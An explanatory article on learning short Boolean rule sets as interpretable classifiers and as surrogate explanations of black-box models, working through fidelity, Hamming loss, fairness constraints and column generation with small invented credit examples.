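# Boolean rule sets as global explanations of black-box classifiers

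## What a rule set is and what it means for one to explain a black box

A Boolean rule set is a classifier short enough for a person to read. It consists of a few clauses, each joining yes/no conditions with AND, and it predicts "yes" for every case that satisfies at least one clause. An organisation can use a rule set to make predictions or to describe a black box, which is a classifier whose outputs people can observe but whose workings are hidden or too complicated to follow. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, showed how to learn short rule sets by integer programming, a kind of mathematical optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Later researchers trained such rule sets on the outputs of black boxes.

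### From raw data to clauses

Binary classification sorts cases into two classes. For example, a lender may have records of past borrowers, each labeled 1 if the borrower proved a high risk and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm uses these records to build a function that takes the facts about a new applicant and returns 1 or 0.

Rule sets use binary features, which are yes/no properties of a case, so most data must be converted first. For a categorical variable such as type of housing, Dash and colleagues create one indicator per category ("housing = rented") and add its negation ("housing ≠ rented"). They compare each numerical variable with a series of thresholds, again with negations, so debt yields features such as "debt ≤ $1,000" and "debt > $1,000". The thresholds are the sample deciles, the nine values that divide the sorted cases into ten groups of equal size. Other researchers divide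 a variable's range into intervals and treat each interval as a category. Expressing "debt > $1,000" may then take several clauses, one for each interval above $1,000, instead of a single condition.

Converting numerical features to binary ones multiplies the number of features. Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*, the journal version of the 2018 paper, used credit histories of about 10,000 people with 23 numerical features. Nine thresholds and their negations turn each numerical feature into 18 binary ones, for up to 414 in all. The conversion also loses detail. If two applicants' debts fall between the same neighbouring thresholds, no rule set can distinguish the applicants by debt, though a black box that takes the exact amounts as input may.

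A condition is one binary feature that a clause requires. A case satisfies a clause if it meets all the clause's conditions, and the rule set joins its clauses by OR. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, or DNF. Dash and colleagues give the example of a credit rule with two clauses: risk is high if the applicant has fewer than 5 accounts, OR has at least 7 accounts AND a debt above $1,000. Here is how it classifies three invented applicants.

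| Applicant | Accounts | Debt | Fewer than 5 accounts? | At least 7 accounts AND debt above $1,000? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | $400 | yes | no | high risk |
| Ben | 9 | $2,500 | no | yes | high risk |
| Carla | 6 | $8,000 | no | no | not high risk |

Carla owes the most and still passes, because under this rule debt matters only for people with at least 7 accounts. Much of the appeal of rule sets is that a loan officer who finds this result absurd can point to the condition that caused it.

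Su, Wei and colleagues (2015) note in *Interpretable Two-level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification* that rule sets can represent any Boolean function of the features if negated features are allowed, whereas a single clause cannot. The rule set can include one clause for each combination of feature values that should give the answer "yes", with each clause matching only that combination. Any classifier that works on binary features therefore has a rule set that reproduces it exactly, but the rule set may be far too long to read. For example, expressing "an odd number of these ten features hold" takes 512 clauses of ten conditions each.

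Length therefore needs a measure. Dash and colleagues define the complexity of a rule set as the number of its clauses plus the total number of their conditions, which gives the credit rule a complexity of 2 + 3 = 5. Su and colleagues count only the features used, which would give it a complexity of 3. Neither number measures understanding directly. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes size as a rough approximation of how comprehensible a model is, and adds that experts in a field may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model to a small one.

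### The mirror form

Conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of ORs. De Morgan's laws link it to DNF by stating that NOT (a OR b) equals (NOT a) AND (NOT b), and that NOT (a AND b) equals (NOT a) OR (NOT b). They turn the credit rule's DNF for "high risk" into a CNF for "not high risk": the applicant has at least 5 accounts, AND has fewer than 7 accounts OR a debt of at most $1,000. Carla meets both parts, but Ben fails the second because he has 9 accounts and owes $2,500.

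The same laws let an algorithm that learns only DNFs produce CNFs. Suppose the label is y and the features are x₁, x₂ and x₃. First flip every label and every feature in the data, so that each 1 becomes a 0 and each 0 a 1. Then run the DNF learner on the flipped data. It might return

NOT y = (NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR NOT x₃.

Negating both sides gives

y = (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃,

which is a CNF for the original label, with the same features in the same groups. Where the data already contain each feature's negation, flipping the features merely swaps each column with its partner. Su and colleagues used the device in the opposite direction, to get DNFs out of an algorithm for CNFs, and Dash and colleagues cite them for the point that their own method can learn either form.

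### Decision lists and decision trees

Two close relatives of the rule set also look like collections of if-then statements. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, defined a decision list as a sequence of pairs, each with a test (an AND of conditions) and an answer, 0 or 1. The last test is always true. The prediction is the answer attached to the first test that the case passes, so a decision list is a chain of IF, ELSE IF and a final ELSE. (Rivest also calls an AND of conditions a "term" and keeps "clause" for an OR, a usage that can confuse readers who come from the 2018 paper.)

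The fixed order matters as soon as the answers differ from line to line. The following decision list makes the same predictions as the credit rule:

1. IF at least 7 accounts AND debt at most $1,000, THEN not high risk
2. ELSE IF fewer than 5 accounts, THEN high risk
3. ELSE IF at least 7 accounts, THEN high risk
4. ELSE not high risk

The third line is false when read alone, because an applicant with 9 accounts and a debt of $300 is not a high risk. It holds only for people who failed the tests above it, so the reader has to keep those negations in mind. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) tested whether this matters in practice by showing people either an unordered set of rules or a decision list and asking which cases fall into which class. People with the unordered set were 17% more accurate and 22% faster. When asked to describe a class in writing, participants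 mostly wrote a loose collection of conditions whichever model they had seen, which is correct for a set but wrong for a list.

That result applies only partly to a DNF. The rule sets in the study covered several classes, with each rule assigning one class. A case could satisfy rules for different classes, or none, so the model also needed a tie-breaking rule and a default answer. Across the datasets, it used one or the other for 14% to 22% of cases. A DNF's clauses cannot conflict, because they all lead to "yes", and its default is always "no". If someone writes a DNF as a decision list, every line before the last gives the same answer, so the order of those lines makes no difference. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore measured an advantage over lists with mixed answers.

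A decision tree tests one condition at a time, branching on each result until it reaches a leaf with an answer. Each path from the root to a "yes" leaf is an AND of conditions, so collecting those paths turns the tree into a rule set. Converting a rule set into a tree can increase its complexity. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) notes that a tree of depth L becomes at most 2^(L−1) rules of length L, but many rule sets of that size fit no tree of depth L. For example, the rule set (A AND B) OR (C AND D) uses four unrelated features. A tree that starts with A must test C and D in two places, once for cases without A and once for cases with A but not B. Written as clauses, its "yes" paths have a complexity of 12, compared with 6 for the original rule set. Such conversions allow only rough comparisons, and Dash and colleagues warn that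 the usual complexity measures for lists, trees and rule sets are not directly comparable.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Su and colleagues, for instance, describe their DNFs and CNFs as examples of "sparse decision rule lists", although the order of the rules doesn't matter. "Rule list" may therefore mean an ordered list, an unordered set or rules taken from a tree, and the surest check is whether the rules contain an ELSE.

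### Two senses of "global explanation"

A local explanation concerns a single prediction, and a global one concerns the behaviour of a whole model. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2020) classify methods in a way that separates two senses in which a rule set can be a global explanation. The rule set can be a directly interpretable model, which makes the predictions itself and which people can understand without a separate explanation. It can also be a surrogate, a second model, usually a readable one, that approximates a more complex model. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) makes the same distinction, using the terms "explanation by design" and "black box explanation".

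Dash and colleagues (2018) train their rule sets on the true labels in the data, without using another classifier. They use a random forest, a large ensemble of decision trees, only as a benchmark for accuracy. To get a surrogate for a black box, one replaces each true label with the black box's output for the same case and runs the same algorithm. The result has the same form, but its meaning changes from "these applicants are a high risk" to "the black box marks these applicants as a high risk".

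Arya and colleagues describe a bank that might want this. It decides on loans using a complicated mixture of statistical models and business rules, which it wants to keep, and its executives want to know whether the process is reasonable overall. Arya and colleagues suggest, as one option, training the method of Dash and colleagues on the existing system's predictions. The existing system would still decide on applications. If the bank had adopted the credit rule itself, it could tell Ben that it refused him because of his accounts and his debt together, since the decision depended on nothing else. With a surrogate, the same clause describes a regularity in the system's outputs, and the system may have reached its decision about Ben in some other way.

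The weaker kind of explanation can still be worth accepting for the sake of accuracy. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) describes the usual trade-off, in which interpretable models are preferable where the task and the data allow them with little loss of accuracy, while methods that explain a black box preserve its full predictive power and provide some transparency. Often there is no choice, because the black box belongs to someone else or is already in use. *Open the Black Box* questions whether global surrogates help even then, arguing that rule-based models trained on a black box's decisions are often either too crude to be accurate or too complex to read.

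### Accuracy and fidelity

The two uses call for different measures. Accuracy is the share of cases on which a model matches the true label. Fidelity is the share of cases on which a surrogate matches the black box's output, whether or not that output is correct. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* traces this distinction to criteria that Andrews and colleagues proposed in 1995 for rules extracted from trained models, mostly neural networks.

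With two classes, each case falls into one of four groups. The numbers below are an invented example with 100 applicants.

| | Rule set agrees with the black box | Rule set disagrees with the black box |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule set right** | both right: 80 | only the rule set right: 4 |
| **Rule set wrong** | both make the same mistake: 6 | only the black box right: 10 |

The rule set's accuracy is the sum of the top row, 80 + 4 = 84%, and its fidelity is the sum of the left-hand column, 80 + 6 = 86%. The black box is right in 80 + 10 = 90% of cases. The six shared mistakes lower the rule set's accuracy and raise its fidelity, and the four cases in which it corrects the black box do the opposite. Correcting the black box's errors therefore makes a surrogate a better classifier but a less faithful description of the black box.

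The accuracies of the two models do not determine how often they agree. If a rule set makes 16 errors and a black box makes 10, fidelity could be as low as 74%, if they err on entirely different applicants, or as high as 94%, if the rule set repeats all 10 of the black box's errors. Fidelity does limit the difference in accuracy, which can be no larger than the share of cases on which the models disagree, here 14 percentage points. A surrogate with perfect fidelity therefore has the same accuracy as its black box.

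Both measures make a model look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the other. In the experiments of Dash and colleagues, two competing algorithms learned rule sets with no clauses on a dataset of liver patients. An empty rule set gives everyone the same answer, yet it was right 71.5% of the time. Likewise, if a black box refuses 5% of applicants, an empty rule set for "refuse" has a fidelity of 95% but doesn't describe whom the black box refuses. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* notes that researchers also measure fidelity by the F1 score. This score penalizes both missed and false "yes" answers and gives no credit for agreement on "no", so the empty rule set scores zero.

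## What the 2018 method minimises

Dash and colleagues formulate choosing a rule set as a single integer program, with a variable for every clause that the available features allow. Its solution is a set of clauses that makes few errors on the training data and stays below a length set by the user. The program has far too many variables to solve directly on a real dataset, but it defines what their algorithm looks for.

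### The integer program

Call a case positive if its label is 1 and negative if its label is 0. In the credit example, the positives are the borrowers who proved a high risk. With cases numbered i and clauses numbered k, the program uses five symbols:

- wₖ is 1 if the rule set includes clause k, and 0 otherwise.
- ξᵢ exists for each positive case, and is 1 if the rule set misses that case.
- Kᵢ is the set of all clauses that case i satisfies, which the data determine.
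- cₖ is the complexity of clause k, equal to one plus its number of conditions.
- C is the largest total complexity that the user allows.

The program is

minimise Σ(positive i) ξᵢ + Σ(negative i) Σ(k in Kᵢ) wₖ

subject to

ξᵢ + Σ(k in Kᵢ) wₖ ≥ 1 for every positive case i,

Σ(all k) cₖwₖ ≤ C,

wₖ = 0 or 1 for every clause k, and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every positive case i.

The method minimises the Hamming loss. The first sum in this loss counts the missed positives. For each negative, the second sum adds one for every selected clause that the negative satisfies.

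The next line is the covering constraint. If the rule set includes at least one clause that positive case i satisfies, the w's add up to at least 1 without ξᵢ, so ξᵢ can be 0. Otherwise, ξᵢ must be at least 1, and minimisation keeps it at exactly 1. The program therefore doesn't need to require ξᵢ to be a whole number.

The constraint with C limits the total complexity of the clauses in a rule set. The shortest possible clause has one condition, which gives it a complexity of 2, so a rule set can have at most C/2 clauses.

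The problem is hard to solve because it has so many w's. Any non-empty selection of features makes a clause, so d binary features give 2^d − 1 clauses. The credit data that Lawless and colleagues used have 347 features once converted to binary, which give more than 10^104 clauses. Column generation, which the next section explains, avoids listing them all.

### Hamming loss by hand

Take a rule set with two clauses, A ("fewer than 5 accounts") and B ("debt above $1,000"), and five invented applicants.

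| Applicant | Accounts | Debt | True label | Satisfies A? | Satisfies B? | Hamming loss | Plain errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 3 | $600 | high risk | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| Emil | 8 | $3,000 | high risk | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Farah | 6 | $900 | high risk | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| Goran | 2 | $5,000 | not high risk | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| Hana | 9 | $200 | not high risk | no | no | 0 | 0 |
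| **Total** | | | | | | **3** | **2** |

The two measures differ only on Goran, who counts as one error but adds 2 to the Hamming loss because he satisfies both clauses. Dash and colleagues interpret the loss as the number of clauses one would have to add or remove to classify each case correctly. Farah would need one suitable new clause, while Goran would need both A and B removed.

This double counting can change which rule set scores best. Suppose A and B are the only clauses available. Using both gives two plain errors, while using A alone, B alone or neither gives three, so using both is best by a plain count. The Hamming loss, however, is 3 in all four cases. If the data also included a second applicant identical to Goran, the empty rule set would have the lowest Hamming loss, 3 compared with 5 for A and B together, although these two rule sets would make three errors each.

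Lawless and colleagues note that the asymmetry reverses for CNF rule sets, where a wrongly accepted negative counts once and a missed positive may count several times. The reversal comes from flipping the labels, which turns the original positives into the learner's negatives.

### Why not count errors directly?

Lawless and colleagues also write out the program that minimises plain errors. It gives every negative case its own ξᵢ, minimises the sum of all the ξ's, and adds the constraint

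wₖ ≤ ξᵢ for every negative case i and every clause k in Kᵢ.

Selecting any clause that Goran satisfies then forces his ξ to 1, and selecting a second one doesn't increase it. This requires a separate constraint for every pair of a negative case and a clause it satisfies. Suppose the data have 20 features and their 20 negations. Each case has 20 of these 40 properties, so it satisfies 2^20 − 1 clauses, or about a million. A thousand negative cases would require about a billion constraints.

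The Hamming program needs no constraints for the negatives. Its second sum can be regrouped by clause as Σ nₖwₖ, where nₖ is the number of negatives that satisfy clause k. Each selected clause then adds nₖ to the sum, regardless of which other clauses the rule set includes. Under a plain count, the amount B adds would depend on whether Goran already satisfied A.

A more compact exact program uses one constraint per negative case, Σ(k in Kᵢ) wₖ ≤ Mξᵢ, where M is the maximum number of clauses in the rule set. The constraint is weak when a solver temporarily allows fractions, as solvers do to bound the best possible answer. With M = 10 and one selected clause in Kᵢ, ξᵢ can be as low as 0.1, so the solver counts a tenth of an error instead of a whole one. Lawless and colleagues found this version faster than the one with separate constraints, but still slower than the Hamming program.

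### How badly the substitute can fail

Lawless and colleagues prove that, for any number k, there are data and candidate clauses for which the rule set with the lowest Hamming loss makes more than k times the smallest possible number of errors.

The smallest version of their construction has six features. Each of the four positive cases has a different three of the first four features and neither of the last two. Both negative cases have all of the first four features; one also has the fifth and the other has the sixth. The four candidate clauses each require a different three of the first four features, so each clause covers exactly one positive case and both negative cases.

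| Clauses selected | Missed positives | Wrongly accepted negatives | Plain errors | Hamming loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Every added clause covers one more positive but adds 2 to the Hamming loss for the negatives, so the loss rises by 1 and the empty rule set has the lowest loss. A plain error count includes the two negatives only once, so all four clauses together make two errors. The same happens for any larger even number of features d, with clauses that each require d/2 of the first d − 2 features. With 20 features, the empty rule set misses all 43,758 positive cases, while the full set of clauses still makes two errors.

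Günlük and Lawless (2021), in *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification*, had given a geometric version of the argument. In their example, the positives lie on a quarter circle, two negatives lie at its centre, and each rule is a line through the centre. Each line therefore passes through both negatives and at most one positive.

The construction relies on a restricted choice of clauses. The 2018 method also allows short clauses and negated features, and with 20 features the single clause "NOT feature 19 AND NOT feature 20" covers every positive and neither negative. The construction also requires an enormous rule set, which the limit C rules out. If a rule set has at most m clauses, each wrongly accepted negative adds between 1 and m to the Hamming loss, so the loss lies between the number of errors and m times that number. The rule set with the lowest Hamming loss therefore makes at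 most m times as many errors as the rule set with the fewest errors. For C = 30, m is 15.

Some applications do exclude short clauses. *Exact and Efficient Methods for Identifying Carcinogenic Multi-Hit Gene Combinations* (Willemsen, Ho and Abeywickrama, 2026) uses the same loss to find groups of mutated genes that distinguish tumour samples from normal ones. In some of its runs every clause must contain six or seven genes, and it uses no negated features. But it allows at most ten clauses, which limits the factor to 10.

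### What happens on real data

A factor of 10 or 15 is a weak guarantee, so the case for Hamming loss rests mainly on experiments. Lawless and colleagues divided each dataset at random into 90% training and 10% test data, and repeated this 100 times. To isolate the effect of the loss, they did without column generation and took candidate clauses from the branches of random forests. They then solved the Hamming program and the compact exact program with the same candidates, choosing C for each by cross-validation, which means testing each value on parts of the training data held back for the purpose. These are some of the averages:

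| Dataset | Cases | Seconds, Hamming | Seconds, exact | Test accuracy, Hamming | Test accuracy, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 48,842 | 1.9 | 278.5 | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| Bank marketing | 41,188 | 0.7 | 165.6 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 19,020 | 7.0 | 270.4 | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| FICO (credit histories) | 9,871 | 6.2 | 214.2 | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| Heart disease | 299 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 81.8% | 82.6% |

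On the adult data, the Hamming program was about 150 times faster and equally accurate. Across 15 datasets, the largest difference in test accuracy was 0.8 percentage points, on heart disease, and the Hamming program was slightly more accurate on two datasets.

The exact program may not have finished on the adult data. Lawless and colleagues give its time limit as 300 seconds in one place and 600 in another, and its average of 278.5 seconds suggests that many runs would have reached the lower limit. Its training accuracy was also slightly lower than with Hamming loss, at 83.0% against 83.1%. With the same clauses and the same C, an exact program that runs to the end can't have the lower training accuracy, although separate choices of C could also explain the gap. The safest conclusion is that Hamming loss does as well in two seconds as the exact program does in several minutes. The heart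 disease data are a cleaner test of the loss itself, because the exact program took well under a second there, and it was somewhat more accurate.

The substitute seems to work because the selected clauses rarely overlap on negative cases, which keeps the Hamming loss close to the number of misclassified cases. On a version of the adult data with about 29,300 training cases, Günlük and Lawless's rule sets had an average Hamming loss of 5,305 and a training accuracy of 81.9%, or roughly 5,300 misclassified cases. With the two measures this close, hardly any negative case can have satisfied two selected clauses.

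Plain errors can also be used to choose the final rule set, with almost no extra computation. While a solver works on the Hamming program, it keeps other rule sets it finds. Lawless and colleagues pick the one with the fewest plain errors on the training data. This raised test accuracy from 73.8% to 75.2% on a diabetes dataset but lowered it from 78.9% to 77.9% on heart disease, and most changes were smaller.

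### When positives are rare

The objective adds one unit of loss for each missed positive and at least one for each wrongly accepted negative. A new clause therefore lowers the loss only if it covers more previously missed positives than negatives. Suppose 100 of 2,000 borrowers are high-risk, and a clause covers 50 borrowers, 20 of them high-risk. That is 40%, eight times the overall rate, but adding the clause to an empty rule set removes 20 units of loss and adds 30, so the program leaves it out.

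Dash and colleagues mention weighting the two sums differently to balance unequal classes, but they don't try it. Patel, Desaulniers and colleagues (2022) do this in *Explainable prediction of Qcodes for NOTAMs using column generation* by multiplying the first sum by a weight P. A first clause is then worth adding if more than 1/(1 + P) of the cases it covers are positive. That threshold is 50% in the original program and 20% for P = 4, so with P = 4 the program would add the clause about the 50 borrowers.

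Patel and colleagues needed the weight because they were sorting notices to pilots into 204 categories. They learned one rule set per category, using notices in that category as positives and notices from the other categories as negatives. For a new notice, the system lists every category whose rule set matches it, and a person chooses from the list. Raising P from 2 to 5 put the right category on the list for 94% of notices instead of 92%, but lengthened the average list from 10.0 to 12.6 categories.

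The number of negatives in the training data had a larger effect. Patel and colleagues trained on a random sample of the negatives, and sampling fewer works much like giving each one less weight. With P = 4, going from 2 negatives per positive to 20 cut the average list from 12.3 categories to 3.5, but the share of notices whose list included the right category fell from 94% to 86%. Anyone fitting a surrogate to a black box that refuses few applicants has the same choice to make, with the refusals as the positives.

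### A limit or a penalty

The program could instead control length by replacing the limit C with a penalty in the loss for each unit of complexity. Dash and colleagues mention this option, and the possibility of using both, but prefer a limit because it gives better control when people need to read the rules. A user who wants a rule set of complexity 15 or less can set C to 15. With a penalty, the user chooses how much weight to give length relative to errors, and finds out the length only after solving the program.

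A penalty can also make some good rule sets impossible to select. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 100 at complexity 2, 95 at complexity 4 and 60 at complexity 6. The rule set of complexity 4 beats the one of complexity 2 only if the penalty is below 2.5 per unit, and beats the one of complexity 6 only if the penalty is above 17.5. No penalty meets both conditions, but capping complexity at C = 4 selects this rule set.

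The disadvantage of a limit is that it does not penalise clauses until the rule set reaches it. Patel and colleagues give an example from the category for approach lighting that is out of service. With C = 30, the program chose six clauses with a total complexity of 22. The first required the abbreviations "U/S" (unserviceable) and "ALS" (approach lighting system) and covered 93.7% of the positive training notices. Each of the last four covered only one notice (0.7%), and one of them required only "U/S" and the number 24. Patel and colleagues describe this as overfitting, meaning that the rules fit accidents of the training data. Since each missed positive added 4 to the program's objective, a penalty of 1.5 per unit of complexity would have removed all four clauses. With a limit alone, the remedy is to choose a smaller C, usually by cross-validation.

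### Limits on error rates across groups

Lawless and colleagues add optional constraints to keep errors from falling more heavily on one group of people than on another. One version limits the difference between groups in the share of positives that the rule set misses. A stricter version also limits the difference in wrongly accepted negatives, but measures it by the average number of selected clauses that each group's negatives satisfy. This average can fail as badly as Hamming loss, because one person who satisfies many clauses can raise it as much as many people who satisfy one each. But in experiments on three datasets, the true differences on the training data stayed within the chosen limit. In one example, predicting whether defendants will reoffend, a limit of 5 percentage points reduced the difference in missed positives between Black and white defendants from 20 points to 1, and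 the difference in wrongly accepted negatives from 22 points to 3.4. Test accuracy fell from 67.2% to 65.1%. Neither rule set ever predicted that a Black woman would reoffend, so both missed every one who did. Lawless and colleagues suggest defining the groups by race and gender together to prevent this.

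## How column generation finds useful clauses without listing them all

The integer program for choosing a rule set has a variable for each of the 2^d − 1 clauses that d binary features allow. One of the datasets Dash and colleagues tested was finished games of tic-tac-toe. Each of the nine squares holds an x, an o or nothing, so indicators for the three values and their negations make 54 binary features, which allow about 18 quadrillion clauses. A perfect rule set for "x has won" needs only eight of them, one for each line of three squares. Column generation keeps a short list of candidate clauses and uses the best solution for that list to work out what a useful new clause would look like. On the tic-tac-toe data, it produced rule sets that were right on every test case and had a complexity of 32, which matches eight clauses plus their 24 conditions.

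Column generation is named for the table used to write out the program, which has a row for each constraint and a column for each variable. Each clause has its own variable, so generating a column means adding a clause.

### Relaxing the program

Dash and colleagues first drop the requirement that each wₖ be 0 or 1, so a solution can include half of a clause. This turns the problem into a linear program, which solvers handle much faster than an integer program. Half a clause means nothing to a reader, but the lowest loss in the relaxed program is never higher than the loss of the best rule set, because every rule set is still a possible solution.

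The relaxed program has as many variables as before, but linear programs of this kind always have an optimal solution with no more nonzero variables than constraints. Here there is one covering constraint for each positive case and one constraint for the length limit C. With 1,000 positive cases, some optimal solution therefore uses at most 1,001 clauses, and deleting all the others would not change the loss.

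The algorithm starts with a restricted program that contains few clauses or none. It solves this program, looks for a missing clause that could lower the loss, adds it and solves again.

### What covering a case is worth

Solving a linear program also yields a dual value for each constraint, which measures how much the best loss would fall if the constraint were slightly looser. The rule-set program has two kinds:

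- μᵢ is what covering positive case i is worth. It lies between 0 and 1, because the program can always leave the case uncovered at a cost of 1.
- λ is the price of length, or how much the loss would fall per extra unit of complexity. It is 0 if the current solution doesn't use up the limit C.

These values make it possible to judge a clause that the restricted program does not contain. The reduced cost of clause k is

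nₖ − Σ(positive i that satisfy k) μᵢ + λcₖ,

where nₖ is the number of negatives that satisfy the clause and cₖ is its complexity. The clause adds nₖ to the Hamming loss, earns the value of the positives it covers, and pays for the length it takes away from other clauses. If the total is negative, adding the clause could lower the loss.

A second linear program, the dual, explains why this test is enough. Its variables are the dual values themselves:

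maximise Σ(positive i) μᵢ − Cλ

subject to

Σ(positive i that satisfy k) μᵢ − λcₖ ≤ nₖ for every clause k,

0 ≤ μᵢ ≤ 1 for every positive case i, and λ ≥ 0.

The restricted program and its dual have the same optimal value. Each clause missing from the restricted program corresponds to a constraint missing from the dual, and a clause has a negative reduced cost when the current dual values violate its constraint. If the dual values violate none of the missing constraints, they also solve the dual for the full list of clauses. The restricted solution is then the best relaxed solution over all 2^d − 1 clauses, although the algorithm has generated only a few of them.

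### The pricing problem

Computing the reduced cost of every missing clause would bring back the original difficulty. Dash and colleagues instead write the search for the lowest reduced cost as another integer program, the pricing problem, which builds a clause from its conditions. It uses these symbols:

- zⱼ is 1 if the clause requires feature j, and 0 otherwise.
- δᵢ is 1 if case i satisfies the clause, and 0 otherwise.
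- Sᵢ is the set of features that case i lacks.
- D is the largest number of conditions that a clause may have.

The program is

minimise Σ(negative i) δᵢ − Σ(positive i) μᵢδᵢ + λ(1 + Σ(all j) zⱼ)

subject to

δᵢ + zⱼ ≤ 1 for every positive case i and every feature j in Sᵢ,

δᵢ ≥ 1 − Σ(j in Sᵢ) zⱼ for every negative case i,

Σ(all j) zⱼ ≤ D,

zⱼ = 0 or 1 for every feature j, and δᵢ ≥ 0 for every case i.

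The objective is the reduced cost, written in terms of conditions. Positives and negatives need different constraints because minimisation pushes their δ's in opposite directions. Covering a positive lowers the objective, so δᵢ rises to 1 unless the clause requires a feature that the case lacks, in which case a constraint prevents it. Covering a negative raises the objective, so δᵢ falls to 0 unless the clause requires none of the features that the case lacks, in which case a constraint forces it to 1. As a result, only the z's need to be explicitly restricted to whole numbers. Setting D to C − 1 adds no restriction, since a longer clause would exceed the limit C by itself, but a user who wants short clauses can choose a smaller D.

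The problem now has one variable per feature and one per case. For the 54 tic-tac-toe features, the solver sets the values of 54 z variables instead of searching a list of 18 quadrillion clauses.

### Four borrowers by hand

In an appendix, Lawless and colleagues work through a dataset with two features and four cases. Here the features have names from the credit example, and the cases are invented borrowers.

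| Borrower | A: fewer than 5 accounts | B: debt above $1,000 | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | 1 | 0 | high risk |
| Jana | 1 | 0 | high risk |
| Kofi | 0 | 1 | high risk |
| Lena | 0 | 0 | not high risk |

Without negated features, there are three possible clauses: A, B, and A AND B, with complexities of 2, 2 and 3. The restricted program starts with none of them, so it misses all three positives and has a loss of 3. Covering any one positive would lower the loss by 1, so each μ is 1. The program uses none of the allowed complexity, so λ is 0. Clause A covers Ivo and Jana and no negatives, so its reduced cost is −2. Clause B covers only Kofi, so its reduced cost is −1. Nobody satisfies A AND B, so its reduced cost is 0.

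With C = 4, the program can include both A and B. The loss falls to 0, and no rule set can do better.

With C = 3, there is room for only one of the two. Suppose the algorithm adds the best missing clause in each round:

| Round | Clauses in the program | Relaxed loss | Best missing clause | Its reduced cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3 | A | −2 |
| 2 | A | 1 | B | −1 |
| 3 | A and B | 0.5 | A AND B | 1.5 |

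In the second round, A covers Ivo and Jana, so their dual values fall to 0, while Kofi's remains 1. In the third round, the relaxed program includes all of A and half of B, which uses 2 + 1 = 3 units of length and leaves Kofi half uncovered. One more unit would make room for the other half of B and lower the loss by 0.5, so λ is 0.5. The only clause not yet in the program covers nobody and would use 3 units, so its reduced cost is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The search stops because this is positive, which means adding the clause would not lower the loss.

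Clause A alone is a real rule set with a loss of 1. No rule set within the limit can have a loss below the relaxed loss of 0.5, and Hamming loss is always a whole number for a rule set, so the lowest possible loss is 1. A is therefore the best rule set within the limit.

### How the search can go in circles

Lawless and colleagues use the same data to explain how column generation can cycle. Each wₖ in the original program is 0 or 1, and an obvious relaxation requires 0 ≤ wₖ ≤ 1. The constraint wₖ ≤ 1 then has its own dual value, which the reduced-cost formula leaves out.

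Suppose C = 4, A and B are both in the program at their upper bounds, and the loss is 0. One valid set of dual values is 1 for each positive case, 0 for length, 2 for the upper bound on A and 1 for the upper bound on B. The pricing problem uses only the values for cases and length, which are the same as in the first round, so it again scores A at −2 and B at −1. The algorithm then adds two clauses it already has, and the next round can end the same way.

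Requiring only wₖ ≥ 0 fixes this. Dropping the upper bound cannot lower the best loss, because a weight of 1 already covers a positive completely and a larger weight only adds length. Without the bound, the total dual value of the positives that A covers can't exceed the penalty for A's length and the negatives it covers. For example, the dual values might be 0.5 each for Ivo and Jana, 1 for Kofi and 0.5 for length. Both clauses then have a reduced cost of 0, so the pricing problem need not return either one.

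### From fractions to a rule set

If every w in the final relaxed solution is 0 or 1, that solution is the best possible rule set. Otherwise, rounding up the relaxed loss may not prove which rule set is best, although it did for the four borrowers. With ten copies of each borrower and C = 3, the relaxed loss is 5 and the loss of A alone is 10, so the bound doesn't rule out a rule set with a loss between 5 and 9.

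A method called branch-and-price can close such gaps. It would split this problem into a version without B and a version that must include B, then run column generation on each. Without B, the best solution is A, with a loss of 10. With B, the remaining unit of length is enough for only half of A, so half of the 20 borrowers who resemble Ivo and Jana stay uncovered and the loss is again 10. No solution is therefore better than A alone. On real data, the splitting can produce a great many versions, and Dash and colleagues consider it too computationally intensive for routine use.

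They finish instead by requiring each w to be 0 or 1 again and solving the integer program with only the generated clauses. This gives the best rule set those clauses can form. It may not be the best overall, because column generation selected the clauses for a program that allowed fractions, and the best overall rule set may need a clause that never looked useful there. The lower bound limits how much better the best overall rule set could be.

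### A bound for an early stop

A lower bound is available even if column generation ends before it runs out of useful clauses. Let z be the loss of the last restricted program and r the lowest reduced cost of any clause, which is still negative. Dash and colleagues show that no rule set within the limit C can have a loss below

z + (C/2)r,

rounded up to a whole number.

To see why, take any rule set within the limit and add the reduced costs of its clauses to z. Since z equals Σμᵢ − Cλ, the sum can be rearranged into three parts:

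- the total of nₖ over the selected clauses, which is the negatives' share of the Hamming loss;
- for each positive, μᵢ times one minus the number of selected clauses that cover it;
- minus λ times the unused length.

For a missed positive, the middle part is μᵢ, which is at most 1, the amount the case adds to the loss. For a covered positive, the middle part is zero or negative, and unused length only lowers the sum. The sum therefore can't exceed the rule set's loss. A rule set has at most C/2 clauses, each with a reduced cost of at least r, so their reduced costs add up to at least (C/2)r.

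The bound is weak in the early rounds. For the four borrowers with C = 3, it is 3 − 1.5 × 2 = 0 after the first round, which is trivial. In the second round it is 1 − 1.5 × 1 = −0.5, which rounds up to 0 again. The bound becomes useful as r approaches zero.

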